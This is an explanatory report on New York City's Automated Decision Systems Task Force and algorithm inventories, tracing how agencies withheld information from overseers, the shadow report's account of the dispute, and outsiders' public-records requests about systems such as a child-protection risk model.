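# Why government algorithm inventories and oversight task forces struggled to obtain information

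## Algorithm inventories, oversight task forces and how information reaches them

Since 2018 governments have tried to find out which algorithms their own agencies use to make decisions about people, but many of these attempts have stalled before producing even a list of these systems. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the United States to create a task force on the subject. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor had appointed its members, officials told the City Council that they did not plan to compile a list of the city's automated systems for the task force or the public, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a shadow report (a report by outside groups on a subject that an official report also covers). Federal agencies also failed to produce lists. A 2020 presidential order required them to publish inventories of their uses of AI, but in the first years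 most published none.

The problem now extends to private companies. Legislators want to know what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are building and what goes wrong in their testing. The obvious ways to find out are the ones governments first tried on themselves, appointing a body to study the matter or sending out a form. These methods had an advantage inside government, where a mayor can dismiss an agency head who will not answer. A mayor cannot dismiss a company's chief executive, but a government can fine a company, which it seldom does to its own departments. The public-sector record is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what might fail with companies.

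### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that makes decisions about people or services, or helps officials make them. New York's Local Law 49 of 2018, which created the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, defines the term very broadly. It covers any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions", with or without machine learning (the technique by which software derives its rules from past data). The task force had to recommend procedures for the systems that city agencies use for decisions affecting the public. Its final report includes the full text of the law (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

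One such system helps to select child-protection cases for review. New York's Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of abuse and neglect, conducts about 50,000 investigations a year and has enough staff to give about 3,000 an extra quality review. Since May 2018, when the mayor appointed the task force, a machine-learning model has ranked the cases for that review. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates, for each child, the likelihood that the agency will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Each case gets the highest score among its children, and reviewers start from the top of the ranking. The agency reports these details in its entry in the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), and adds that the score decides only which cases get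 the review and that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see it.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that a senior specialist reviewing a flagged case may direct investigators to interview relatives or consult the agency's lawyers, steps they might otherwise have skipped. The agency does not tell the family or the family's lawyer that the algorithm flagged the case.

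A second example is the algorithm that the city's Department of Education uses to assign pupils to high schools based on their choices. The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, raised two complaints about it in comments to the task force, which the institute included in its *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). An error had sent 144 students false rejections from a sought-after school, and families could appeal only on set grounds such as medical hardship, so they could not argue that the system had made a mistake. The same compilation contains testimony from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, about police use of face recognition software, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a collection of known faces and returns the most likely matches.

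A pupil knows that some procedure placed her in a school, but a parent whose case the model flagged, or a suspect whose photograph the software matched, may never learn that an algorithm was involved. The practical argument for an inventory is that people cannot challenge or ask about a system they don't know exists.

### Task forces and inventories

Local Law 49 gave the mayor 120 days to convene a task force and let him choose its members. He appointed officials from agencies such as the police and education departments, along with academics and advocates. The task force had 18 months to deliver recommendations on six subjects, including how a person could get an explanation of a decision that a system had helped to make, and how the city could detect whether a system disproportionately affected people of a particular race, age or disability. The recommendations were not binding on the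 city, and the task force had to dissolve 60 days after delivering its report.

Janet Haven and Andrew Selbst, of the research institute Data & Society, argued to the City Council that the task force needed the details of specific systems and access to the people who ran them. Haven and Selbst (2019) wrote in *Open Algorithms Law* that what is fair in child services cannot be inferred from what is fair in public housing, so a task force that could not look at real cases could give only generic advice, which the city could have found in the academic literature. The field was changing quickly, and the task force wanted its recommendations to fit tools that did not yet exist. That was a reason to avoid tailoring the recommendations too closely to current tools, but it only weakly justified not looking at those tools at all.

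An inventory is a standing list that agencies fill in and update, usually once a year. Federal agencies compile use-case inventories, which list each use of AI separately, so one piece of software may appear several times. New York City has had to publish a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools since 2020, according to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). The current list is based on a later statute, Local Law 35. For each tool, the agency states the purpose, the year of first use, the supplier if there is one, the data that went into it and the form of the output. A tool belongs on the list if it uses machine learning or a similar method of data analysis and makes or assists decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests.

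In the March 2026 edition, 58 agencies took part. Nineteen of them reported 86 tools, and the other 39 are listed with a zero. Each zero is a nil return, a formal statement that an agency or company has nothing to report. Nil returns are useful because they put an answer on the record under the agency's name, and anyone who later finds an unlisted tool can hold that answer against the agency. When an agency is simply missing from a list, a reader cannot tell whether it had no tools, overlooked the request or refused it.

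The agencies under oversight decide what to list in these inventories and write the descriptions themselves. In the entry for the child-protection model, for example, the agency describes the input as its own administrative data about a family's past and present involvement with child welfare. Internal documents that The Markup obtained list 279 variables, and the factors that raise or lower a score include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caretaker's mental health. The agency has since retrained the model, so both descriptions may be accurate for their dates, but someone who has only the inventory cannot check this and would probably not think to ask.

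### Statutes, executive orders, memoranda and subpoenas

What an overseer can demand depends on whether its authority comes from a statute or an executive order. A statute is a law passed by a legislature; New York City's are called local laws. It stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down, and it can give one body rights against another that a judge will enforce. An executive order is an instruction from a president, governor or mayor to the agencies under that person's control. It is quick to issue, and a successor can cancel it with a signature. It generally cannot impose duties on private companies unless a statute supplies the authority.

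In the federal system, memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rank below executive orders. OMB is the White House office that instructs federal agencies on their inventories, and its memoranda turn a statute or an order into working instructions on what to include, in which format and by what date. An agency that ignores a memorandum has to answer to the White House, but a member of the public would normally have no grounds to sue for the missing inventory.

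In New York, Local Law 35 currently requires the algorithm inventory, and a 2022 executive order puts the Office of Technology & Innovation in charge of producing it. A later mayor could give the job to another office by issuing a new order, but abolishing the inventory would take a new local law.

An information power is a legal right to obtain documents, answers, or access to systems or premises from someone who may not wish to give them. The best-known example is the subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. A person who defies one can face a judge's order and then punishment for contempt. Courts can issue subpoenas, as can many legislative committees and any agency authorized by statute. Public-records laws, such as New York State's Freedom of Information Law, give a much weaker right, but anyone can use it. The agency may refuse a request by citing one of the law's exceptions,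 and a requester who thinks the exception does not apply has to go to court.

Local Law 49 gave the task force no subpoena and no other information power. Its members could ask.

### Six steps from the agency to the overseer

Six things have to go right before a fact about an agency's software can reach the people who oversee it. Later sections discuss them roughly in this order.

1. Someone has a right to ask. Chancey Fleet, a technologist at the New York Public Library, raised this at a hearing in May 2019 whose transcript is the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force's *Public Engagement Forum* (2019). She told the members that they were "perhaps not empowered to demand" the openness they needed, and advised them to ask anyway and keep a record of "answers and silences". Two of the members wanted more than that. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich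 and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, had already urged the Council to give the task force legal authority to request information if the city went on withholding it.

2. The request says what counts. If the definition is too wide, the overseer drowns in trivial entries; the task force thought that Local Law 49's wording arguably took in spreadsheets and internet searches. If it is too narrow, an agency can leave out the very system the overseer had in mind and still be telling the truth. A word like "materially", in the test for New York's current inventory, hands part of that judgement to the agency.

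3. The agency knows what it runs. A head office may be unaware that one of its divisions has bought a tool, or that a supplier has added a predictive feature to software the agency has owned for years. The AI Now Institute complained that some New York agencies, when answering public-records requests, had claimed not to understand the capabilities of technology they were using at the time. Whether that was ignorance or an excuse, the person asking got nothing.

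4. No exemption or supplier contract blocks disclosure. An exemption is a rule that lets an agency withhold information, and Local Law 49 had generous ones: nothing in it required disclosure that would break another law, interfere with police operations, compromise public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. Suppliers lean on the last of these. Contracts matter because a city has the most leverage before it signs one, and Rashida Richardson, the editor of the shadow report, argued in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) that New York should buy only from firms willing to disclose the details of their technology.

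5. Someone checks the answer. New York's agencies certify their own entries. The Office of Technology & Innovation reviews them before publication but has no mechanism for verifying all of them independently, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), a summary of a council hearing. The office did say it was willing to follow up when someone raised a concern about a particular tool, which helps only if that person already knows about the tool.

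6. Something happens if the answer is missing or false. The consequence might be a court order, a cut in funds, or the agency's name in a published list of those that failed to reply. The New York task force could not agree on this even for the permanent office that it wanted the city to create. Some members favoured giving the office powers of enforcement, others objected, and the final report recommended only the functions on which everyone could agree.

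The order matters because a later step cannot repair a failure at an earlier one. An auditor might compare every line of an inventory with the software it describes, find no errors, and still miss a system that the definition allowed the agency to omit. Even heavy penalties for false statements have no effect where nobody had the right to demand a statement. Each failure has to be fixed at the step where it occurred, by whoever has the power to fix it. Only a legislature can create a missing right to demand information, negotiators can fix the terms of a bad supplier contract when they agree the next one, and an agency that does not know which systems it runs has to find out.

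## The New York City task force and its dispute over access

The bill that became Local Law 49 originally required much more than a list of systems. James Vacca, a Bronx council member who chaired the City Council's Committee on Technology, introduced it as Int. 1696 on 24 August 2017, in a draft of about a hundred words. Any agency that used an algorithm to target services, impose penalties or direct policing would have had to publish the source code. The agency would also have had to run data sets submitted by the public through the system and return the results, according to the Council summary in the NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017).

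Vacca recalled in ArtsJournal's *New York City’s Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017) that the police precinct in his district could not explain the formula behind its staffing. The Council also could not readily find out how much the city spent on algorithmic services, or how much of New Yorkers' data went to outside contractors. The bill the Council passed less than four months later no longer required any disclosure.

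### From source code to a task force

Vacca recalled in the Columbia Journalism Review that the committee's hearing on 16 October 2017 drew its largest crowd in recent history. Most of the public witnesses supported the bill. City officials endorsed its aim but objected to its scope. Don Sunderland, a deputy commissioner in the city's information-technology department, told the committee that publishing code would give attackers a roadmap to crucial city systems, Education Week (2017) reported. He thought old software was the most exposed and that the city might struggle even to identify the relevant code for some of it. Officials also feared that people would learn to game the systems that allot city services. Representatives of the mayor's office also raised concerns about New Yorkers' privacy, according to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*.

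Taline Sanassarian of Tech:NYC, a trade group with about 500 members, testified that forcing companies to put proprietary code on public websites could discourage them from working for the city. *Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing*, a set of rough notes by an attendee, abehmiel, includes a warning that it may contain mistakes. In the notes, officials predict a deluge of information, most of it about software nobody cares about, and argue that code is only a small part of how an agency reaches a decision.

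Neil Dorosin, who had helped to introduce New York City's high-school matching system, told Education Week that the algorithm behind it was already public and that anyone could read about it on Wikipedia. Parents still found it baffling. Even witnesses who wanted openness doubted that source code was the right thing to request. Helen Nissenbaum, Thomas Ristenpart and a colleague from Cornell Tech proposed something short of full publication, with more emphasis on the data that the systems used. They also warned the committee that companies would make overbroad claims to secrecy if the law let them.

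One of the October and November drafts, which Richardson describes in the shadow report, would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in city agencies, with its purpose and the decisions it helped to make. For each system, the mayor would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed statement of the legal or other obstacles. The same draft would have created a task force. ArtsJournal describes an intermediate draft that would have required agencies to give the task force the information it needed, and reports that the administration rejected it. Richardson and ArtsJournal may be describing the same draft or two different ones.

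The objections raised at the October hearing do not apply well to a list of systems. A system's name and purpose contain no code for a hacker or competitor to exploit, and the draft allowed the city to withhold technical details if it gave its reasons. Freddi Goldstein, a spokeswoman for the mayor's office, defended the administration's position by saying that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would breach the city's agreements and scare off other suppliers. That argument would rarely justify concealing the purchase itself, which the city could disclose without publishing the product's contents.

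A more likely obstacle was the work involved. According to the notes from the October hearing, the city had no comprehensive list of its data analytics teams. If City Hall did not know which teams were doing this work, it presumably had no list of their tools either, and somebody would have had to go from agency to agency to make one. This is a guess, since no official gave it as the reason for rejecting the draft, but it would explain why the administration resisted a requirement that would have revealed so little confidential information.

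Vacca was also short of time, because term limits meant he was in his last month on the Council. He said that many of the parties wanted to go more slowly than his first bill did. On 7 December 2017 the committee amended the bill, removing all the disclosure requirements but keeping the task force. The Council approved it four days later by 47 votes to 0. The one remaining phrase about disclosure was in the list of subjects for recommendations, which required the task force to consider making technical information public "where appropriate".

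Richardson adds that no city official said at the time that listing the existing systems was outside the task force's job. The outside members who joined in 2018 could therefore reasonably assume that they would see the information the Council had stopped requiring agencies to publish.

### The date it became law

Richardson dates the law to 17 January 2018 but gives 11 May 2018 as the mayor's deadline for convening the task force. The law allowed 120 days for this, which would have ended on 17 May if counted from 17 January.

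The bill creating the task force became law on 11 January 2018, though some accounts give the date as 17 January. In New York City a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. The Council sent this one to Mayor Bill de Blasio on 11 December 2017, so his time ran out on 10 January. The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), its online file on the bill, records that the bill became law under the City Charter on 11 January and that the mayor returned it unsigned on 17 January. The later date probably spread because it appears in the city clerk's certificate, at the end of the official text in the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018). Counting from 11 January, the mayor missed the deadline by five days when he announced the task force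 on 16 May.

### What Local Law 49 allowed

The law asked the task force for recommendations on six subjects:

- criteria for deciding which of the city's systems should be subject to the procedures it recommended;
- a procedure for a person affected by a decision to request and receive an explanation of it;
- a procedure for finding out whether a system disproportionately affects people by age, race, disability or another listed characteristic;
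- a procedure for dealing with harm to a person from a system that has such an effect;
- a process for publishing enough about each system for the public to assess how it works and how the city uses it;
- the feasibility of archiving the systems and their data.

Each of these is hard to do well without having seen some systems. For example, whether an archive is feasible depends on what the agencies store and in what form.

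The mayor or his designee appointed the members and the chair. The law covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, so the same official chose the people who would examine the systems and the heads of the agencies that ran them. By the time of the final report, the task force had 17 members and three co-chairs. Eleven members came from outside city government, including academics, civil-rights lawyers and Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC. The other six members and all three co-chairs were city officials. The outsiders held 11 of the 20 seats, but their majority gave them little power because the group recommended only what it could agree on.

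Two paragraphs of the law dealt with sensitive information. Paragraph 2 let the mayor, his designee or the chair limit attendance at any meeting that might consider information whose disclosure would break the law, interfere with police work, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary material. This can be read as a way to exclude inconvenient members. It also shows that the drafters expected at least part of the task force to receive sensitive information, since they would otherwise have had no reason to limit attendance.

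Under paragraph 6, the law did not require the city to follow the recommendations or require anyone to disclose information in those same categories. The disclosure exemption seems odd because the rest of the law contains no duty to disclose. It may be a remnant of the earlier drafts. The exemption did not prohibit disclosure. Agencies could show the members their systems if other laws and their contracts allowed it, but they could also ignore requests.

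### Requests and refusals, 2018 to 2019

The task force began work in the summer of 2018 and spent much of its first year on what counted as an automated decision system, a question it never settled. It later described a research phase that included briefings on the city's administrative courts, procurement rules, privacy protocols and enforcement of human-rights law. None of these briefings was about a particular algorithm.

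Outside members repeatedly asked for examples. Albert Fox Cahn, who took part during 2018 on behalf of a Muslim civil-rights group, wrote in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure* that the members got no details of how even simple systems worked. To make the request easier to answer, the members drew up "ADS Cards", forms on which the people who built or ran a system would fill in specific facts about it. The cards, adapted from research on documenting machine-learning models, were the closest thing the task force had to a questionnaire for agencies. Stoyanovich and Barocas later told the Council that the city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons that remained unclear to them.

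Pressure then came from elected officials. At a hearing on 12 February 2019, council members complained that the task force had done little to involve the public. On 26 March the city comptroller, whose office audits city agencies, wrote to the chairs with questions about eight types of automated system that agencies were using. Richardson's timeline includes no reply. The comptroller's decision to ask the task force is curious, because it had been trying for months to get answers of its own. The comptroller may have hoped that the chairs, as senior mayoral officials, could obtain the information even if the members could not.

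On 4 April the Committee on Technology, by then under Council Member Peter Koo, called the chairs to report on their progress. Jeff Thamkittikasem, who chaired the task force and directed the Mayor's Office of Operations, testified that the city had no plan to compile a list of its systems. The chairs intended to write criteria for what counted as a system. Under questioning they conceded that the task force had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any system in use in New York City. The Verge reported that officials could not identify a single system for the task force to study in detail, and that one official admitted the work was taking longer than expected.

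Stoyanovich and Barocas gave their joint testimony at the same hearing. They told the committee that the city had never identified a system to the members, and had suggested only the day before that it might provide two examples, at some unspecified date. They argued that the task force could not weigh the city's concerns about privacy and security "in the abstract", without basic details of the systems and of the specific risks that disclosure would create. They asked the Council to consider giving members a legal right to request information. They also asked for more time if collecting information required it, and for the Council to supervise the task force more closely. They added that members did not know how or why the city was making decisions about the task force itself.

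The Council had stronger options than a hearing. Its Committee on Oversight and Investigations has subpoena power, as Richardson points out, and the Council could have amended the law as the two members proposed. Richardson's timeline includes neither a subpoena nor an amendment. Koo sent Thamkittikasem detailed follow-up questions on 26 April, and Thamkittikasem replied on 22 May. Meanwhile, the AI Now Institute urged the chairs to interpret their mandate more broadly so that the report could include concrete proposals on problems that were ready for action.

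Members aired their disagreement at the task force's two public forums. On 30 April someone asked whether the final report would contain any real examples from the city, and outside members replied by describing the continuing dispute over access. The chairs ended the public comments half an hour early and, according to Richardson, gave no explanation. At the second forum, on 30 May, the chairs answered questions from the audience until other members began to interject with their own answers. Several complained about the slow progress and how little the city would tell them.

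### The official account and the shadow report

De Blasio released the task force's report on 19 November 2019. In its chapter on challenges, the task force described the dispute as a disagreement among its members. Some strongly believed that they needed to review at least a few of the city's systems. Others doubted that it was possible to identify tools that met the law's broad definition, or to be sure that members could lawfully see them. The task force wrote that it eventually developed protocols for legal review, obtained approvals and reviewed four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

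The shadow report came out on 4 December. Richardson and the other contributors had written it before they saw the official version, and they did not revise it in response. They gave a harsher account, in which members repeatedly asked for information about current systems but many agencies resisted or supplied only selective information "about one system".

Although their accounts differ, the chairs and the dissenting members told the Council at the same hearing that the task force had reviewed no city system by 4 April 2019. That was nearly eleven months after the appointments and a little over seven months before the report appeared. The admission embarrassed the chairs, so there is little reason to doubt it. Nobody has claimed that the task force ever received a list of city systems.

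This also means that the four reviews must have taken place after the hearing. The dispute was still open at the end of April, when the task force, by its own chronology, was moving from research to public meetings and collecting proposals. Anything the members learned from the four agencies therefore came late in their work.

The four examples are harder to reconcile with "one system". Richardson's phrase might mean one system in total, or one from each agency that cooperated at all, and the second reading fits the official account exactly. Timing could also explain the difference. The two press sources that Richardson cites for the claim date from April and September 2019, and Cahn, who wrote the September article, had left the task force by the end of 2018. However, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute who stayed on the task force to the end, endorsed the shadow report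 by name. She could have objected if its account of the agencies was badly wrong, though she was a leading critic of the process and hardly neutral.

The public record does not show how much the members saw in those four reviews. The task force's report does not name the systems, give the dates or describe what the agencies presented. A review might have been an hour of slides or a close look at the data and error rates. The dissenters had asked for enough detail to write useful recommendations, and the report does not show whether they got it.

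The record also leaves unclear who refused to provide information. Richardson blames the agencies, whereas Stoyanovich and Barocas blame "the City". Members' requests went through the chairs, who were mayoral officials, so the requests may have stopped at City Hall and never reached the people who ran the software. In that case, a legal right to request information would have helped only if ordinary members could use it without the chairs' consent.

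Six agencies had officials on the task force who could in principle have briefed the other members. The official from the Administration for Children's Services ran its research and analytics division, and the agency had begun using a model to rank child-protection cases in the month the members were appointed. Yet the task force did not include Children's Services or the Department of Social Services, which also had a seat, among the twelve agencies and offices it thanked for providing insights or briefings.

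### The city's reasons

Some of the city's caution was sensible. Agencies hold children's case files and police intelligence, and they owe confidentiality to the people in those files and to their suppliers. More than half the task force's members were outsiders, including a researcher at Microsoft, the founder of a research group at Google and the head of a technology trade association. A supplier could fairly object to the city showing its product to these members. The law's broad definition was also a real difficulty, because officials who could not tell which systems it covered would have had trouble drawing up a complete list.

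But the members had asked for examples as well as a complete list, and anyone could choose a clear example even if the definition left other cases uncertain. A model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse, for instance, is an automated decision system on any reading of the law.

Confidentiality was also a weaker reason to withhold information about some systems than about others. The high-school matching algorithm was public before the task force existed. So was the source code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, software that the medical examiner's office had used to analyse difficult DNA samples. A federal judge lifted the protective order on the code in October 2017, and ProPublica published it. The city had stopped using the tool for new cases, but thousands of past criminal cases had relied on it. Task force members could read about both systems, but they could not learn from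 public material how officials had used the results and handled the errors. The agencies could have told them that without exposing any secret code. Even so, in April 2019 officials could not offer a single system for detailed study.

The four reviews also weaken the city's case. If lawyers could clear examples from the police and three other agencies in the last months of the process, they could probably have cleared some in the first months. Privacy and security explain why a review needed care, and perhaps why it took a while, but not why nothing happened for most of a year. The lawyers may have been working on the protocols throughout that time, but the task force published no dates that would show it.

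### The effect on the recommendations

The task force collected more than 400 proposals from the public, experts and its own members, and reduced them to eight recommendations in 27 parts. Most of these left to others the work that the law had assigned to the task force. The law required criteria for deciding which systems needed oversight, but the task force listed considerations, such as a tool's complexity and how seriously it could affect a person's liberty or finances, and left the framework to a new central office. That office would also write the guidelines on how agencies should answer people who question a decision. The task force put archiving among its unresolved topics, noting that it was unclear which parts of a system the city could feasibly keep.

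The task force gave more concrete advice on discrimination, recommending that agencies at least compare outcomes and error rates across the groups a system might affect. But a competent statistician could have given even this advice in 2018 without serving on the task force.

The proposed reporting rules were weaker than the autumn 2017 draft, which covered every system and required the city to explain in writing anything it withheld. Under the 2019 recommendations, agencies would use the central office's guidelines to choose their own highest-priority tools and report on them "when possible given relevant legal and security considerations". The reports would go through another legal and security review before publication. Some members had wanted agencies to report much more, including the reasons for using each system, its technical features and any evaluations, but the group did not agree.

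Stoyanovich and Barocas had predicted in April that a report without real cases would be too abstract to apply. The report was abstract, but lack of access was only part of the cause. The task force attributed the generality to its search for consensus and to how quickly the field was changing, and acknowledged that agreement had sometimes meant choosing "more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". A group of twenty that included both the police department and its critics might have produced an equally vague report even with a complete inventory.

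Missing information seems to have most affected the criteria for ranking systems by priority, since it helps to know what the systems are. The task force concluded that a framework needed more time and examination and could vary from agency to agency. The obvious way to test one would have been to apply it to a few dozen real systems.

The task force failed to agree on enforcement powers for the central office for a different reason. It described its debates over what such an office could lawfully do as even harder than those over what it should do, and more facts about the city's software would not have settled the legal question. As a result, it recommended a permanent office without an agreed means of making agencies answer, which the task force had also lacked.

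De Blasio created a post for an algorithms officer on the day he released the report. A week later, on 26 November 2019, Koo introduced a bill to require annual reporting on city agencies' automated decision systems. The Council had dropped the public list from Int. 1696 almost two years earlier.

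## The shadow report and other attempts to find out from outside

The AI Now Institute published its own list of the city's automated systems on 11 April 2019, a week after the task force's chairs told the City Council that they would not compile one. Its staff built a chart of known systems from press reports and other public documents, grouped them by issue and added examples from other places. Richardson, then the institute's director of policy research, said they wanted the public to have basic information before the task force's forums.

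The shadow report's advice to individual agencies draws on the chart. The advice covers the algorithm that assigns pupils to high schools, the assessments that help decide which jail inmates can join programmes, the risk scores that courts consult when setting bail, the travel-time models used for Fire Department staffing, and police software.

A chart compiled in this way can include a system only after somebody has written about it. In December 2019, nineteen months after the Administration for Children's Services began using its model for ranking child-protection cases, the shadow report still treated the model as something the agency might not yet have. It urged the agency to study other places "before proceeding to pilot any predictive analytics tools". Some of the best-informed outsiders in the city either did not know about the model or could not confirm it. They also had to ask the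 health department to state publicly whether it used social-media data to monitor epidemics.

Outsiders knew even less about how the systems worked or how often they were wrong. Journalists tend to write about a system when it fails. In June 2019 the AI Now Institute cited three recent failures to the task force: the school-matching error, a face recognition pilot on the Robert F. Kennedy Bridge that detected no faces within acceptable limits, and a fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly cut off small shops from food-subsidy payments. Only the school error involved an agency that Local Law 49 covered, because a state authority runs the bridge and the subsidy is a federal programme. Nobody could work out an error rate from cases like these, because the agencies had not published how many decisions the systems got right.

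### Who wrote the shadow report

Richardson edited *Confronting Black Boxes*, and 26 other people contributed. Eight of them were also from AI Now, and most of the rest worked for civil-rights and legal groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center. Twenty-two organisations endorsed the report.

These people had campaigned on the issue for two years. Richardson had testified on Vacca's original bill in 2017, when she worked for the New York Civil Liberties Union. In January 2018, the coalition behind the shadow report wrote to the mayor to suggest members for the task force, and at least six of those people took part. In August 2018, it sent the chairs detailed recommendations and a list of more than 127 experts and advocates to consult. It also drafted questions for its members to ask the task force at the May 2019 forum. Richardson described the shadow report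 as a "last resort" after months of failed attempts to work with the task force, according to PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report*.

The contributors wrote the shadow report before the official report appeared, so they do not assess the city's recommendations or its claim that members had reviewed four systems. The mayor's office replied to PoliticsNY that 19 of the 20 members and chairs supported the official report. If so, nearly all the outside members who had complained about access accepted the result, though a member could agree to eight general recommendations and still think badly of the process. Of the members still serving at the end, only Whittaker endorsed the shadow report.

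The contributors' involvement matters less for their account of public events, because they linked to the records. These include transcripts of three Council hearings and both public forums, the written testimony, the coalition's letters, the task force's press releases and its checklist for identifying an automated decision system. Readers can compare the contributors' version of the April 2019 hearing, for example, with what the chairs said.

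The contributors also recorded things the city had not publicised. Until February 2019 the task force's website had only an "About" page and a contact page. The chairs and some of the mayor's staff met a handful of local advocates and experts without telling the other members. The task force held three community meetings in the summer of 2019, none of which appeared on its website. The contributors had to rely on the press and on members who would talk to learn what happened in closed sessions, so that part of the account is harder to check.

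### Recommendations on access to information

Members of New York's task force had no right to the information they asked for. The shadow report therefore argued that any similar body needs the power to request and obtain information about every existing system. It did not explain how such a body would enforce a request that an agency ignored. It suggested that the comptroller work with the Council's oversight committee, which can issue subpoenas, to get records that the comptroller's office could not obtain alone.

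The contributors wanted this authority to come without special exemptions, because they thought those in Local Law 49 left agencies too free to decide what to withhold. They proposed that the public list include every system. An agency that wanted to withhold some details about a system would have to justify this in writing to the Council and the comptroller, who would hold annual hearings on the subject. This is easier to defend than requiring agencies to publish everything, since a police department can name a tool without explaining how to evade it.

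The contributors conceded that a task force would struggle to analyse every system thoroughly, and said it should have the power to select representative ones. In New York, the city seems to have made the selection. An agency that picks its own example has an obvious reason to pick one that works well. But task force members cannot tell whether a system is representative unless they know roughly what else exists, so they would first need some kind of list.

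They also asked for a budget to pay independent experts to investigate systems and assess them technically and legally, and to support members who could not take part as a normal part of their jobs. New York's experience only partly supports this recommendation. The task force was offered free expert help and, by the contributors' own account, consulted few of the people on the coalition's list. A group of Harvard graduate students built a website, automating.nyc, to explain the subject to residents without the city's involvement. A budget would have helped a task force that wanted outside advice, but the chairs had shown little sign of wanting it.

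The mayor's office had argued in 2017 that the city's agreements with suppliers were an obstacle to disclosure, so the contributors proposed changing the agreements. They said the police department should sign no contract that restricts audits of a system or bars disclosure of basic facts about it, and agencies should avoid suppliers that refuse to waive trade-secret claims. Where an existing contract was an obstacle, the agency would have to publish the supplier's name, the contract, its expiry date and an explanation of the obstacle, so that the public would know when the city could next negotiate. The AI Now Institute had told the task force about a precedent, a recent Idaho law that stops suppliers of pretrial risk-assessment tools from claiming trade secrecy.

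The task force was temporary and could not compel anyone, so the contributors asked the Council to create a permanent, independent government body. This body would help implement new rules, enforce them, and decide when changes in technology called for new ones. The contributors also suggested tying part of an agency's funding to disclosure standards, with external auditors checking whether the agency had met them. By then, de Blasio had placed his new algorithms officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations, whose director had chaired the task force.

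The coalition had already proposed the permanent body, the list without exceptions and the use of contracts to get information from suppliers in its letter of August 2018, when the task force had barely started. The demands for investigatory authority, freedom to choose which systems to examine and a budget for experts came later, so they are better evidence of what the dispute taught the people involved.

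In January 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union, four of whose staff had contributed to the shadow report, testified in favor of a broad disclosure requirement for all agencies. NYCLU (2020) argued that this would let the public learn which automated systems the government uses, how widespread they are and what decisions they make.

### Public-records requests

The coalition could document the task force thoroughly because hearings, forums and bills leave public records. Most information about the systems is in agencies' files, and outsiders have to request it under the state's Freedom of Information Law. MuckRock, a news site that helps people file such requests and publishes the correspondence, used AI Now's chart as a starting point and requested records on the systems listed there, according to its *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*.

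Beryl Lipton, a MuckRock reporter, sent several records requests to New York agencies at the end of November 2019. In *Predictive analytics at NYC Administration for Children’s Services* (Lipton 2019), she asked for ten categories of records, from source code to training materials. After three extensions, the agency released three partly redacted documents: an agreement with the City University of New York, a 2016 document about building capacity for predictive modelling in child welfare, and a New York University statement of intent.

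The agency refused to release the code, saying disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety. It withheld the input data because state law makes such records confidential. It also withheld validation studies, which test a model's accuracy, and descriptions of the data fields, calling both internal government material. It said it had searched for audits, annual reports and reports to oversight bodies and found none.

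A description of the fields contains no family's data, although the case files themselves need protection. The list of variables that The Markup later obtained shows how much such a description could have told the public. The agency's answers may also have been narrower than the request. It tied them to the software in an October 2018 press release, which Lipton had cited as an example, so its search may have missed tools the press release did not mention.

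A requester also has to guess which office holds the records. When Lipton asked the Department of Correction and the Civil Court about algorithms that assess defendants before trial, neither had responsive documents, as she recorded in *Pre-trial criminal risk assessment algorithm*. The courts did use such a tool, and the shadow report's contributors knew that the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice and the New York City Criminal Justice Agency had been redesigning it since 2017.

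Lipton's request in *Income discrimination and tenant harassment risk automated and predictive algorithms* (2019) went to several offices. According to Lipton's record of the replies, the buildings and housing departments had no responsive documents. The Mayor's Office of Data Analytics postponed its answer six times, the last time to August 2022. It then closed the request because it needed more information from her and had received no reply within five business days.

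Responses to public records requests are often slow, whatever the subject. Reinvent Albany's *NYC Government Flouting FOIL* (2025) found that 16% of the requests filed with the city in 2024 were still open a year later, and attributed the slow responses to agencies not adding staff or money as demand grew. A long wait is therefore poor evidence that an agency is hiding an algorithm, though the person who filed the request still goes without the information in the meantime.

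People who can afford a lawsuit sometimes get more information. Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center told the task force in May 2019 that the center had requested records on the police department's predictive policing software, which uses past crime data to estimate where crime will occur. The department denied the request and then an appeal. The center sued, and a little over a year later a judge ordered the department to produce many of the records. The department took almost another year to hand over some of them. Díaz said the center still did not fully understand how the system worked, and he asked the task force to evaluate it. AI Now warned that the cost and time of such cases could deter people from challenging a refusal.

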